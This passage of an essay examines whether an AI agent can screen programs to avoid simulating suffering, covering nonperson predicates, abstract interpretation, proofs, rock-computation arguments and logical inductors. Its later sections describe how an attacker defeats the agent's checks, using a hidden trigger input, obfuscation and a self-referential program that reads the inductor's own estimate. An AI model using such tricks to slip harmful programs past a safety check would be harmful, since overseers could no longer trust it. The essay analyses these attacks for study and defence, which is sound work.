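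A one-sided test can exist even if Hertel is right that consciousness is undecidable. It may also be much faster than the programs it examines, because Hertel's limit on fast detectors applies only to detectors that answer correctly about every program. Several one-sided tests can also be combined, and if none of them ever clears a person, any program that at least one of them clears is safe.

The designers need to know some property that every conscious program must have, but they don't need a full theory of consciousness. One such property might be a minimum number of steps. Hertel's program K becomes conscious in as few steps as any program can, so if K needs at least a thousand steps, a predicate can clear any program that stops sooner. This predicate would clear S on small inputs, but probably no useful model of a human being. Nobody knows how many steps K needs. Yudkowsky admitted in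 2008 that he had no non-trivial nonperson predicate.

### The search for loopholes

Yudkowsky expects an AI's search for accurate models of people to expose any flaws in the predicate. Suppose an AI considers a trillion models of somebody and uses the most accurate one that the predicate clears. If one in a billion of these models is a person that the predicate wrongly clears, about a thousand such people are among the candidates. They may well be the most accurate models left, so the AI is likely to choose one of them despite the low error rate.

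Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives a stranger example in its page on "mindcrime", Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm done by an AI's own thinking. Suppose the predicate approves all models of gravity. A sufficiently large system of bodies attracting each other could encode a computer that simulates a human being, so the AI could obtain a forbidden model in an approved form. A predicate therefore can't safely approve an entire class of programs if that class can express every computation.

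One reply is to approve models only up to a certain size. A model of ten planets that fits into a few kilobytes of memory is presumably too small to contain a person. Another reply is to prove that the predicate never approves a model that contains a person, which would leave no flaw for a search to find. But such a proof needs a definition of a person, and if the definition leaves out some kinds of people, the search may find models that contain them.

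Arbital also suggests building a limited AI that models other minds using only a few narrow kinds of model that are almost certainly not conscious. Such an AI would lack some ordinary abilities, because even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

### Could the test create a person?

Bogdan Butnaru raised another difficulty in a comment on Arbital. The predicate is itself a program, so running it might create a person. The danger is obvious if the predicate simulates the program it examines, as Hertel's detector does. But a sophisticated analysis might create people as by-products even when the program it examines is harmless. The agent cannot use the predicate to check that running the predicate is safe, because each check is another run that would have to be checked first, and so on without end.

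Asking a powerful AI to solve the problem is similarly circular. To predict what we would conclude about personhood after a thousand years of thought, the AI would probably have to simulate people thinking about it. Arbital concludes that asking is safe only if somebody has already solved the problem. One could reply that an AI needs only a rough idea of our views to know that we would object to such a simulation, and that it can ask us about doubtful cases. But a rough idea may not be enough for programs unlike anything people have discussed.

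Butnaru's regress stops if the designers can show by other means, before anyone runs the predicate, that no run of it will create a person, whatever program it examines. This seems feasible for a predicate that reads through a program a few times and keeps a small table of notes.

Alexei Andreev, another commenter, suspects that any sufficiently large computation, even multiplying two enormous numbers, is likely to create sentient life. If so, running S on a huge input is no safer than running the predicate, and the agent should avoid huge computations altogether. But Andreev's example uses numbers with far more digits than any physical computer could store, so we can conclude little from it about a predicate that does a modest amount of work.

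### Analysing a program without running it

Programmers already use one-sided tests that examine a program without running it, a practice called static analysis. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed a general theory of such tests, called abstract interpretation, in the 1970s. An abstract interpreter follows the program's instructions but replaces the values with descriptions of them, such as "positive".

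The simplest descriptions are signs. Cousot (2019), in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, traces the rules for them to the seventh-century Indian mathematician Brahmagupta. Adding a positive number to zero or to another positive number gives a positive number. The sum of a positive and a negative number can have any sign, so an analysis that tracks only signs has to record "unknown".

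Suppose an agent wants to know whether this version of T ever simulates agony:

```
input n
total := 0
odd := 1
repeat n times:
    total := total + odd
    odd := odd + 2
if total < 0: simulate a person in agony for an hour
output total
```

The analysis goes as follows:

1. Before the loop, total is zero and odd is positive.
2. One round adds a positive number to each, so both are then positive.
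3. After at most one round, therefore, total is zero or positive, and odd is positive.
4. Another round from there makes both positive, which step 3 already covers, so further rounds add no new possibilities.

Whatever n is, total is never negative after the loop, so the simulation never runs and the agent can clear the program. The analysis went through the loop only twice, while the program would go through it a million times on an input of a million.

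An analysis can also track ranges, which tell it more. For example, if n is at least 0, then n + 5 is at least 5 and so never less than 3. Signs show only that n + 5 is positive. For the loop in T, the ranges develop like this:

| Rounds so far | Range of total | Range of odd |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| at most 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| at most 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| at most 3 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 7 |
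| any number | 0 or more | 1 or more |

Each row comes from applying one round to the ranges in the row above and merging the result with those ranges. With these steps alone, the upper limits would grow forever and the analysis would never finish. To get the last row, the analysis uses widening, which puts infinity in place of a limit that keeps growing. Another round changes nothing, so the analysis stops.

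### When the analysis has to answer "don't know"

Now replace the line about the simulation with these two:

```
d := n × n − total
if d < 0: simulate a person in agony for an hour
```

This program is just as harmless, because total equals n × n after the loop and d is always 0. But the sign analysis establishes only that n × n and total are each zero or positive. The difference between two such numbers can have any sign, so the analysis has to answer "don't know". A range analysis has to give the same answer, since both numbers can be anything from 0 upwards.

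Cousot gives an even simpler example, x − x. The rules for signs do not record that the two numbers are the same, so if x is positive, the sign of x − x comes out as unknown.

Both analyses err on the safe side because they consider all of a program's possible runs and some impossible ones. In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Cousot pictures the states that a program must avoid as a forbidden zone. If none of the runs considered enters the zone, no real run does. If one does, the analysis raises an alarm, which may be false because that run may be impossible. Ordinary testing considers only some of the possible runs, so it can miss one that enters the zone.

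This safety depends on every rule being correct. In 1972, Michel Sintzoff published a sign analysis that counted zero as positive and treated a positive number times a negative one as negative. It therefore classed 0 × (−1) as negative, although the result, 0, counts as positive. If a program simulated agony whenever 0 × (−1) is at least 0, an agent using this rule would clear it, and the agony would take place. To avoid such mistakes, Cousot calculates every rule from a definition of what the signs mean, in steps that a machine can check.

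The rules also have to match the machine's arithmetic. On a machine that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, adding two positive numbers can give a negative result if the sum is too large to store. If T runs on such a machine, the analysis above wrongly clears it.

### There is no best analysis

An analysis that tracked the equation total = k², where k is the number of completed rounds, would clear the second program. But more precise analyses usually take more computation, and no analysis can avoid every false alarm. Similar limits apply to the more flexible notions of behaviour that Baldan and colleagues studied.

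Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, prove that there is no best analysis for non-trivial extensional properties. If a sound analysis answers "don't know" about a program that has the property, somebody can add that program's text to a list of exceptions. The new analysis is still sound and clears one more program. The best analysis would therefore have to clear every program that has the property, and Rice's theorem rules that out.

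An analysis may need to work well on only one family of programs. According to *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the field, industry uses tools that give very few or no false alarms for particular kinds of programs and properties. Cousot and Cousot (2006) report a successful analysis that aimed to prove that certain errors can never occur while the Airbus A380's electric flight control software runs. Engineers write such software in a regular style and want it to pass the analysis, whereas an AI looking for accurate models of people could produce programs of any form.

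An agent that wants to avoid simulated agony must also know which states to put in the forbidden zone. This is easy in the examples, where one line of the program plainly contains the simulation and the analysis only has to show that the program never reaches that line. It is harder if the agony is spread over thousands of ordinary-looking instructions.

### Programs that come with a proof

The agent could clear the second program if it knew that T computes squares. Whoever wrote T can supply this knowledge by adding a claim about the loop:

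```
input n
total := 0
odd := 1
k := 0
while k < n:    (claim: total = k × k, odd = 2 × k + 1, k ≤ n)
    total := total + odd
    odd := odd + 2
    k := k + 1
output total
```

The new variable k counts the rounds. The claim is a loop invariant, which means that it is true before every round and still true when the loop ends. To be sure that the program squares every input, one has to check four things:

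1. *The claim is true at the start.* When k is 0, it states that total = 0, odd = 1 and 0 ≤ n.
2. *Each round keeps it true.* By the algebra that showed that S and T agree, a round that starts with k² and 2k + 1 ends with (k + 1)² and 2(k + 1) + 1. The round began with k < n, so k + 1 ≤ n.
3. *It gives the right output.* When the loop ends, k is no longer less than n. The claim includes k ≤ n, so k = n and total = n².
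4. *The loop ends.* The natural number n − k gets smaller by 1 in every round, which cannot go on forever.

This is a proof by induction, and it covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines. No number of test runs could do that.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof of this kind. The recipient checks the proof before running the program and does not have to trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the program still has the guaranteed property.

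A proof can help even when the agent can't tell what a program computes by reading it. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit for S so well that no fast test can tell the result from an obfuscated circuit for T. That person can give the agent the original circuit and the random numbers the obfuscator used. The agent can then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same text.

### Checking a proof and finding one

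A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check such a list line by line, so it is decidable whether a text is a proof that T computes squaring.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A program can check all texts in order of length, and it will find a proof if one exists but otherwise search forever. No method can decide in every case whether a proof exists, because such a method would solve the halting problem. If M halts, any reasonable proof system can prove that X_M computes squaring by listing the steps of M. If M never halts, X_M does not compute squaring, so a sound system has no proof that it does.

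Cousot and colleagues make a related comparison between analysers, which must produce a statement about a program, and verifiers, which only have to check one. A verifier can check any statement of the form "this program halts on input 0 within m steps" by running the program for m steps. But an equally powerful analyser would have to output the smallest correct m if the program halts, and report that it had found no limit only if the program never halts, so it would solve the halting problem too.

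No sound proof system can prove, for every program that computes squaring, that it does so. The reason is the same as for why no sound list of rewriting rules is complete. A variant of G searches for a proof, instead of a chain of rules, that the variant itself computes squaring. This variant squares every input, but the system cannot prove that it does, so an agent that requires a proof will reject it.

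A proof checker does simple, repetitive work, so it is the kind of program that could stop Butnaru's regress. Searching for the proof may be riskier, because someone who wants to prove that a model of a human is not a person may be tempted to run the model to see how it works.

### Languages in which every program halts

The fourth check on T, that the loop ends, is unnecessary in some languages. In 1967, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie described a language whose only loops are of the form "repeat n times", with n fixed before the loop begins. Every program in this language halts. S and T both have versions in it, but the root-finder does not, because it searches without a limit.

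If every program in a language halts and a procedure can list all the programs, the language cannot express every computable function that is defined on all inputs. Consider the function that runs the nth program on the input n and adds 1 to the output. It is computable and defined for every n, but it differs from the nth program's function at the input n, so no program in the language computes it. Therefore, nobody can write an interpreter for the language in the language itself.

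Other languages accept more programs by looking for evidence that they halt. Agda, a language for writing both programs and proofs, normally accepts a recursive definition only if a test can confirm that it halts. This test is one-sided, so Agda also rejects some definitions that would halt.

Equivalence can be undecidable even in a language where every program halts, such as Meyer and Ritchie's. The earlier program runs M for n steps and outputs a wrong square only if M has halted. Their language can express this program because the number of steps is fixed in advance. The program is equivalent to S exactly when M never halts.

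The restriction does help with finding differences. If a program in this language does not compute squaring, an agent can discover this by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, since every run ends and one eventually gives a wrong answer. In an unrestricted language, the agent could get stuck on an input for which the program never halts.

Equivalence becomes decidable if the language has no loops or conditions and can only add, subtract and multiply, because every program then computes a polynomial. For example, multiplying out (n + 1) × (n + 1) − 2 × n − 1 gives n², so a program that computes this expression is equivalent to S. But T can't be written in this language.

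None of this would stop a program from simulating an hour of agony, because the simulation has a fixed length and can be written even in a language where every program halts.

### Proofs written by machines

Proofs about programs used to take so much skilled work that it was rarely practical to require them. Language models are reducing that work. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks programs against a formal specification. The benchmark removes hints such as the loop invariant in T, and a model has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program.

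When DafnyBench came out, the best model succeeded on about 68% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later evaluation in which the best single model solved about 89%, and about 96% were solved by at least one model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, with more than 12,000 problems, in which models must write verified programs from formal specifications. When that benchmark came out, the success rate in Lean, another language for programs and proofs, was only 27%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do now.

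The agent does not have to trust the model that writes a proof, because the checker will reject the proof if it is invalid. The agent can therefore refuse to run any program that lacks a proof, and this policy excludes fewer useful programs as proofs become easier to produce.

If a proof about one program is hard to find, the agent can also ask for a different program. As *Diversifying to Verify* (2026) notes in its subtitle, some programs for the same task can be easier to verify than others. S hardly needs a proof, while T needs a loop invariant. An agent that only wants squares can use S, but one that values adding odd numbers has to find the invariant.

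Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes a test in which seven open-weight models received 11 programming problems in ordinary language and had to produce verified Dafny programs. Five models failed every problem. The best, Gemma 4-31B, solved six of the 11 when given five attempts at each.

A program can also pass because its specification requires too little, the problem named in the title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026). Take the specification "whenever the program outputs a number, that number is n²". T meets it, but so does an endless loop that outputs nothing. For squaring, we can fix this by also requiring the program to halt on every input. Nobody yet knows how to write the specification for a nonperson predicate, and without one, even a machine that can prove almost anything can't verify such a predicate.

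## What finite runs can establish

Rice's theorem is about programs, and a program has infinitely many possible runs. A finished run has one input and finitely many steps. An agent might therefore value particular runs instead of programs. For example, it might want S to run on the input 4 without caring what S would do on any other input.

### Checking a trace

On the input 4, S passes through two states, while T passes through five and ends with total = 16 and odd = 9. A procedure can check any computable property of these traces:

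| Property of the trace | S on 4 | T on 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is the square of the input | yes | yes |
| Some state contains a 9 | no | yes |
| There are at most three states | yes | no |

Unlike any extensional criterion, the agent can also distinguish S from the program that simulates an hour of agony and then squares its input, because the simulation fills most of that program's trace.

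However, the property has to be computable. For example, no procedure can decide whether a program's output is the number of a program that halts on input 0, even though this is a property of a finite trace.

A trace can also come too late for an agent that wants to prevent agony. The agent can check the trace after every step and stop the machine at the first forbidden pattern, but some of the agony may have happened by then. Predicting whether a run will ever reach such a pattern is as hard as the halting problem.

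One trace also reveals little about the function a program computes. If a doubling program differs from S only in the line r := n + n, the two have the same trace on the input 2, so an agent that values only traces must value the two runs equally.

### Reading a trace off a rock

We can say that a machine's total is 9 at some moment only if we have decided which physical states count as 9. In 1988, Putnam used this to argue against the computational theory of mind, which he had himself proposed. He argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind.

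Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. Putnam held that an object such as a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from its changing surroundings always affects it. We can therefore divide five minutes of the rock's history into five stages that have no state in common, and let each stage stand for one state of T. We could equally well let the stages stand for the states of the root-finder on the input 16:

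| Stage of the rock | Read as T on 4 | Read as the root-finder on 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | total = 0, odd = 1 | r = 0 |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | total = 1, odd = 3 | r = 1 |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | total = 4, odd = 5 | r = 2 |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | total = 9, odd = 7 | r = 3 |
| 12:04 to 12:05 | total = 16, odd = 9 | r = 4 |

If a program returns to an earlier state, two stages of the rock represent the same program state. If such readings count as computation, an agent that values squaring will find it in every rock. An agent that wants to prevent agony can do nothing to prevent it, because every rock also simulates a person in agony.

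Chalmers objects that the rock's stages follow one another by luck. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the stage standing for a total of 4 might not have led to the one standing for 9. A real computer in the first state goes to the second no matter how it reached the first. It also has states for steps that a particular run doesn't use. Chalmers argues that Putnam's construction reproduces only one trace of a program, which is not enough to run it.

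This reply does not help an agent that values traces, because such an agent wants only one trace. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) similarly argues against Chalmers that, over any finite period, every open system goes through the trace of a given program on a given input.

Requiring reliability does not exclude enough systems either, as Chalmers shows with a system that contains a clock and a dial. The clock reliably goes through a long series of states, and the dial stays at whatever setting it has. If the dial's setting stands for T's input, the system counts as being in the ith state of T's run on j when the dial is at j and the clock is at i. The system would have gone through the right states in the right order whatever the dial's setting had been, even though nothing in it adds numbers.

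The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* surveys several stricter conditions. One is that each state must cause the next. A rock warming in the morning sun fails this condition because the sun, not the rock's present temperature, causes its next temperature. Chalmers also requires a separate physical part for each component of the computation. T would need one part for the total and another for the odd number, and the clock and the dial have no such parts.

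Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024 that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the computation's course as the computational state it stands for does. If a rock's rising temperatures stand for 0, 1, 0 and 1, each temperature indicates how many steps have passed, which a 0 or a 1 does not, so the rock does not meet this requirement.

Another proposal is to prefer readings that a short program can produce. This seems especially useful to an agent with values. The table for the rock has to list every state of T's run, so whoever writes it has already done the additions. One short rule about voltages, however, covers every run of an actual computer.

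None of these conditions guarantees a single reading. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, point out that some systems carry out several computations at once under any of the usual conditions. For example, a circuit might square 8-bit numbers and keep the last eight bits of the result, with high voltage representing 1 and low voltage representing 0. If low voltage represents 1 and high voltage 0, the same circuit maps n to 255 minus the last eight bits of (n + 1)², so an input of 4 gives 230. Both readings are correct for every input, so reliability gives no basis for choosing between them.

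Hemmo and Shenker conclude that physics can single out one computation as the mental one only if kinds of mental state are identical to kinds of physical state. Accepting this would mean giving up the idea that silicon and nerve cells can support the same mind. An agent could instead include in its values a choice of how to interpret physical states as computations. That seems acceptable for squaring, but whether somebody is in agony should not depend on how an observer labels voltages.

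### What the machine would have done

Many of these conditions are about what a system would have done in other circumstances, which a single trace does not show. Consider a program that replays a recording of T:

```
input n
total := 0, odd := 1
total := 1, odd := 3
total := 4, odd := 5
total := 9, odd := 7
total := 16, odd := 9
output total
```

On the input 4, this program goes through the same totals and odd numbers as T. But it outputs 16 on every input, and few people would say that it adds up odd numbers. An agent that wants to exclude it might require the right behaviour on other inputs. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism also relies on a counterfactual test.)

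Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this requirement causes trouble for computational theories of consciousness. He claims that the following three statements cannot all be true:

1. Any machine that runs a certain program on a certain input has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
2. Only a machine that carries out a non-trivial computation can have the experience.
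3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

To prove this, Maudlin describes a clockwork machine called Klara that runs the program and uses a row of water troughs as its memory, each storing one bit by being full or empty. We record one run and rearrange the troughs so that the run visits them from left to right, with pipes connecting troughs that stand for the same memory cell. A simple arm can now make the same changes by moving along the row, filling some troughs from a hose and opening the drains of others. As with the replay program, the arm's movements don't depend on the contents of the memory, so by statement 2 it feels nothing.

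Now we attach a float to each trough and connect it by a chain to a copy of Klara, frozen at the corresponding step by a block of wood in its gears. If a trough's contents ever differ from those in the recorded run, its float moves and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It does what Klara would do on any input, so it runs the program, and by statement 1 it has a toothache on the recorded input. But on that input, the floats and the copies of Klara don't move. The physical activity is the same as when the arm works alone, so by statement 3 there should be no toothache.

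Small changes sharpen the conflict. Hanging a thin strip of metal between the gears of each frozen copy would make the gears jam if the block came out. Olympia would then no longer run the program, and the toothache should disappear, even though the strips touch nothing.

This is a serious problem for an agent that wants to prevent simulated agony. If it counts only the trace, replaying a recording of the agony is as bad as the original simulation. If it also requires the right behaviour on other inputs, somebody could "end" the agony in a machine like Olympia by hanging up a few strips of metal, without changing the motion of any part that had been moving.

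One response to Maudlin is that the physical activity does change when the strips go in, because the machine would now behave differently on other inputs. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. Removing pins far from the ball's path changes where the ball would have gone after a different push, but not how it actually moves.

Another response is to reject statement 3. Maudlin replies that two recordings of a brain could then match neuron for neuron even though the person was conscious during only one of them, because somebody had cut an unused connection after the first recording and before the second. This is hard to believe, but it does not make computationalism inconsistent.

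Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still viable once we distinguish them.

Maudlin favours looking at the causes that are active during the run. In T, the total becomes 9 because the machine adds 5 to 4. In the replay program, it becomes 9 because a line sets it to 9 whatever the previous total was. An agent could therefore value a trace that also records which instruction produced each state. This trace is still finite, so a procedure can check it. It distinguishes T from the replay program, and squaring 2 from doubling 2.

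Some counterfactuals remain, because a part of a machine is an adder only if it would have added other numbers correctly. But the agent has to consider them only for parts that were active during the run, so the frozen copies of Klara no longer matter.

### Random trials

An agent that cares about what a program does on other inputs can try some of them. Comparing two programs on every 64-bit input would take centuries, but a random sample is enough to detect any difference that is not too rare.

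Suppose two programs give different outputs on at least 1% of the possible inputs. A randomly chosen input misses the difference with a probability of at most 0.99. If the agent chooses m inputs independently, the probability that all of them miss it is at most 0.99ᵐ. For this to be below 1%, we need

0.99ᵐ < 0.01, or m > ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2.

459 trials are enough, whether there are a thousand possible inputs or 2⁶⁴. In general, if the programs differ on a fraction ε of the inputs, about 4.6/ε trials give the same assurance.

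Each trial still takes as long as the programs take to run. T goes through its loop n times, so at a billion rounds a second, a single trial on a typical 64-bit input would take centuries. On 20-bit inputs, 459 trials take about a quarter of a second, and checking all the inputs takes about nine minutes.

The probability that a program that passes is right also depends on how likely it was to be wrong before the test, so the result does not mean that this probability is 99%. Suppose that every program the agent receives either squares all its inputs or is wrong on exactly 1% of them. If half the programs are wrong, a program that passes has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If 99% of them are wrong, the chance is about 50%.

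The method also needs a finite set of inputs, or at least a weighting of the inputs, because no probability distribution makes all natural numbers equally likely. If a program might run forever, the agent needs a time limit for each trial.

Random trials are almost useless against rare errors. Let c be a 64-bit number that a programmer has chosen, and consider this program:

```
input n
if n = c: output n × n + 1
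otherwise: output n × n
```

The program is wrong on one input, c, out of 2⁶⁴. The probability that 459 random trials include c is 459/2⁶⁴, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the program almost certainly passes. With a billion trials, the chance of finding c is still about one in 18 billion. For a 99% chance of finding it, the agent would need about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ random trials, more than the number of inputs.

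Whether this matters depends on how people will use the program. If the inputs are random, the error will probably never occur. But the programmer knows c and can enter it at any time. If the second line simulated a person in agony instead of adding 1, the agent would have approved a program that could cause agony on command. Reading the text reveals the problem in this program, but obfuscation can hide c.

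### Probabilities for unproved facts

Random trials give evidence about many inputs at once, but the agent may have other evidence too, such as a partial proof or experience with similar programs. It would be natural to combine all this into a probability that the program computes squaring.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The rules of arithmetic imply that T computes squaring, so an agent that is certain of these rules must be certain about T before it has found the proof. In general, it must be certain of every theorem.

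*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities that avoids this. In an imagined market, each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the probability the agent assigns to the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

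Traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. Each trader is a strategy computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only the money spent before the sentence is proved, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

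Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders into one, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain over all days is less than one dollar. Each trader's orders have to change continuously with the prices, because otherwise such prices might not exist.

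Each sentence's probability converges to 1 if the sentence is provable, to 0 if it is refutable, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 otherwise. Together, these limiting values obey the laws of probability.

The inductor also learns patterns long before the prover can prove the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program p squares every input, and the prover can prove each sentence "p outputs n² on input n" by running p, but can never prove the general claim. As n grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth sentence approaches 1, even if the run would take far more than n days. But its probability for "p computes squaring" settles below 1, because that sentence has no proof.

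If there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns frequencies. Suppose 1% of the programs in a long series give a wrong answer on some test input, and no efficient method can pick out the faulty ones better than chance. The inductor's probability that the next program is right then approaches 99%. Similarly, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, it assigns a probability of about 10% to such a digit being 7.

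None of this guarantees anything about a particular day. If we replace all the prices on day 23 with zeros, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can gain an unlimited amount from one bad day.

The agent also cannot calculate how long it has to wait. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every provable sentence and every level below 100%, a day after which the sentence's probability stays above that level. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the probability is lower than the rule allows. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its probability settles below 100%, so the second search succeeds. But no procedure can decide provability in a system strong enough to describe programs, so no such rule exists.

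Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It is extremely slow, and it does not choose which questions to work on. A bounded agent would have to use cruder estimates, with weaker guarantees or none.

### Expected value in place of a verdict

With probabilities, an agent can act without deciding whether a program is one of the valued ones. Suppose that running a harmless program is worth 1 to the agent and that running a harmful one is worth −999. If the probability that a program is harmless is q, the expected value of running it is

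q − 999(1 − q) = 1,000q − 999,

which is positive when q is above 0.999. The agent can run the program in that case and leave it alone otherwise. It no longer needs premise 3 of the dilemma, which demands the right verdict on any program.

Garrabrant and colleagues also define expected values for quantities between 0 and 1 that have a definite but possibly unknown value. One such quantity equals 1 if p computes squaring and 0 otherwise. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can compute it for every p, but the agent can still have an expectation for it. Another is the fraction of 64-bit inputs that p squares correctly. An agent that values each correct square equally can use this fraction directly and will rightly not care about a single error among 2⁶⁴ inputs.

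The agent still has to define what it values, because without a definition of which programs simulate agony, it has no definite quantity to estimate. If it is uncertain between several definitions, it can give each one a weight, but no theorem about logical inductors determines the weights.

### Programs chosen to mislead the estimate

Estimates are less useful when somebody chooses the programs in order to defeat them. If the agent always tests the same 459 inputs, anyone who knows the list can write a program that is right on those inputs and wrong on all others. The agent can prevent this by choosing its inputs at random after receiving the program.

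Having many programs to choose from also helps an attacker. Among a million programs that are each wrong on 1% of inputs, about 9,900 will pass 459 trials. Running 1,833 trials instead reduces the chance that any of them passes to less than 1%. A modest number of extra trials therefore protects against common errors, but an attacker can use rare errors instead.

A logical inductor faces a more direct attack, because the recursion theorem lets a program calculate the inductor's opinion of that very program. Suppose the agent runs a program if the inductor's probability that it is harmless is at least 0.999. For each day n, an attacker can write this program:

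```
input k
q := the inductor's probability on day n that this program is harmless
if q is at least 0.999: simulate a person in agony for an hour
output k × k
```

The program is harmless exactly when q is below 0.999. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probabilities for such a series of sentences approach the threshold, here 0.999, and stay so close to it that no trader can profit from guessing which side they are on. The probabilities are also right on average, since the proportion of harmless programs in the series keeps returning arbitrarily close to 99.9%.

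This does not help the agent. On day n, the agent refuses the nth program if it is harmless and runs it if it simulates agony. Each decision looks roughly break-even, but the agent loses 999 on every program it runs.

The agent can defend itself by adding a small random amount to its threshold each time, which the attacker's program cannot predict. The chance that the agent runs a program then changes continuously with the probability. The theorem about average errors covers selections of this kind, so the proportion of harmful programs among those the agent runs should repeatedly return close to 0.1%, and at those times the agent roughly breaks even.

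An attacker can also exploit the way the inductor learns frequencies. Suppose the attacker disguises harmful programs so well that no efficient method can tell them from harmless ones. The inductor can then rely only on how often earlier programs turned out to be harmful, which the attacker controls. The attacker might send one harmless program, then 10 harmful ones, then 100 harmless ones, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar sequence to show that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities and still look badly calibrated after a billion or a trillion days.

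The attacker can also send a thousand harmless programs and then a harmful one. The definition of a logical inductor rules out unlimited gains for a trader, but it allows any finite number of serious mistakes. Even one may be too many for an agent that wants to prevent agony.
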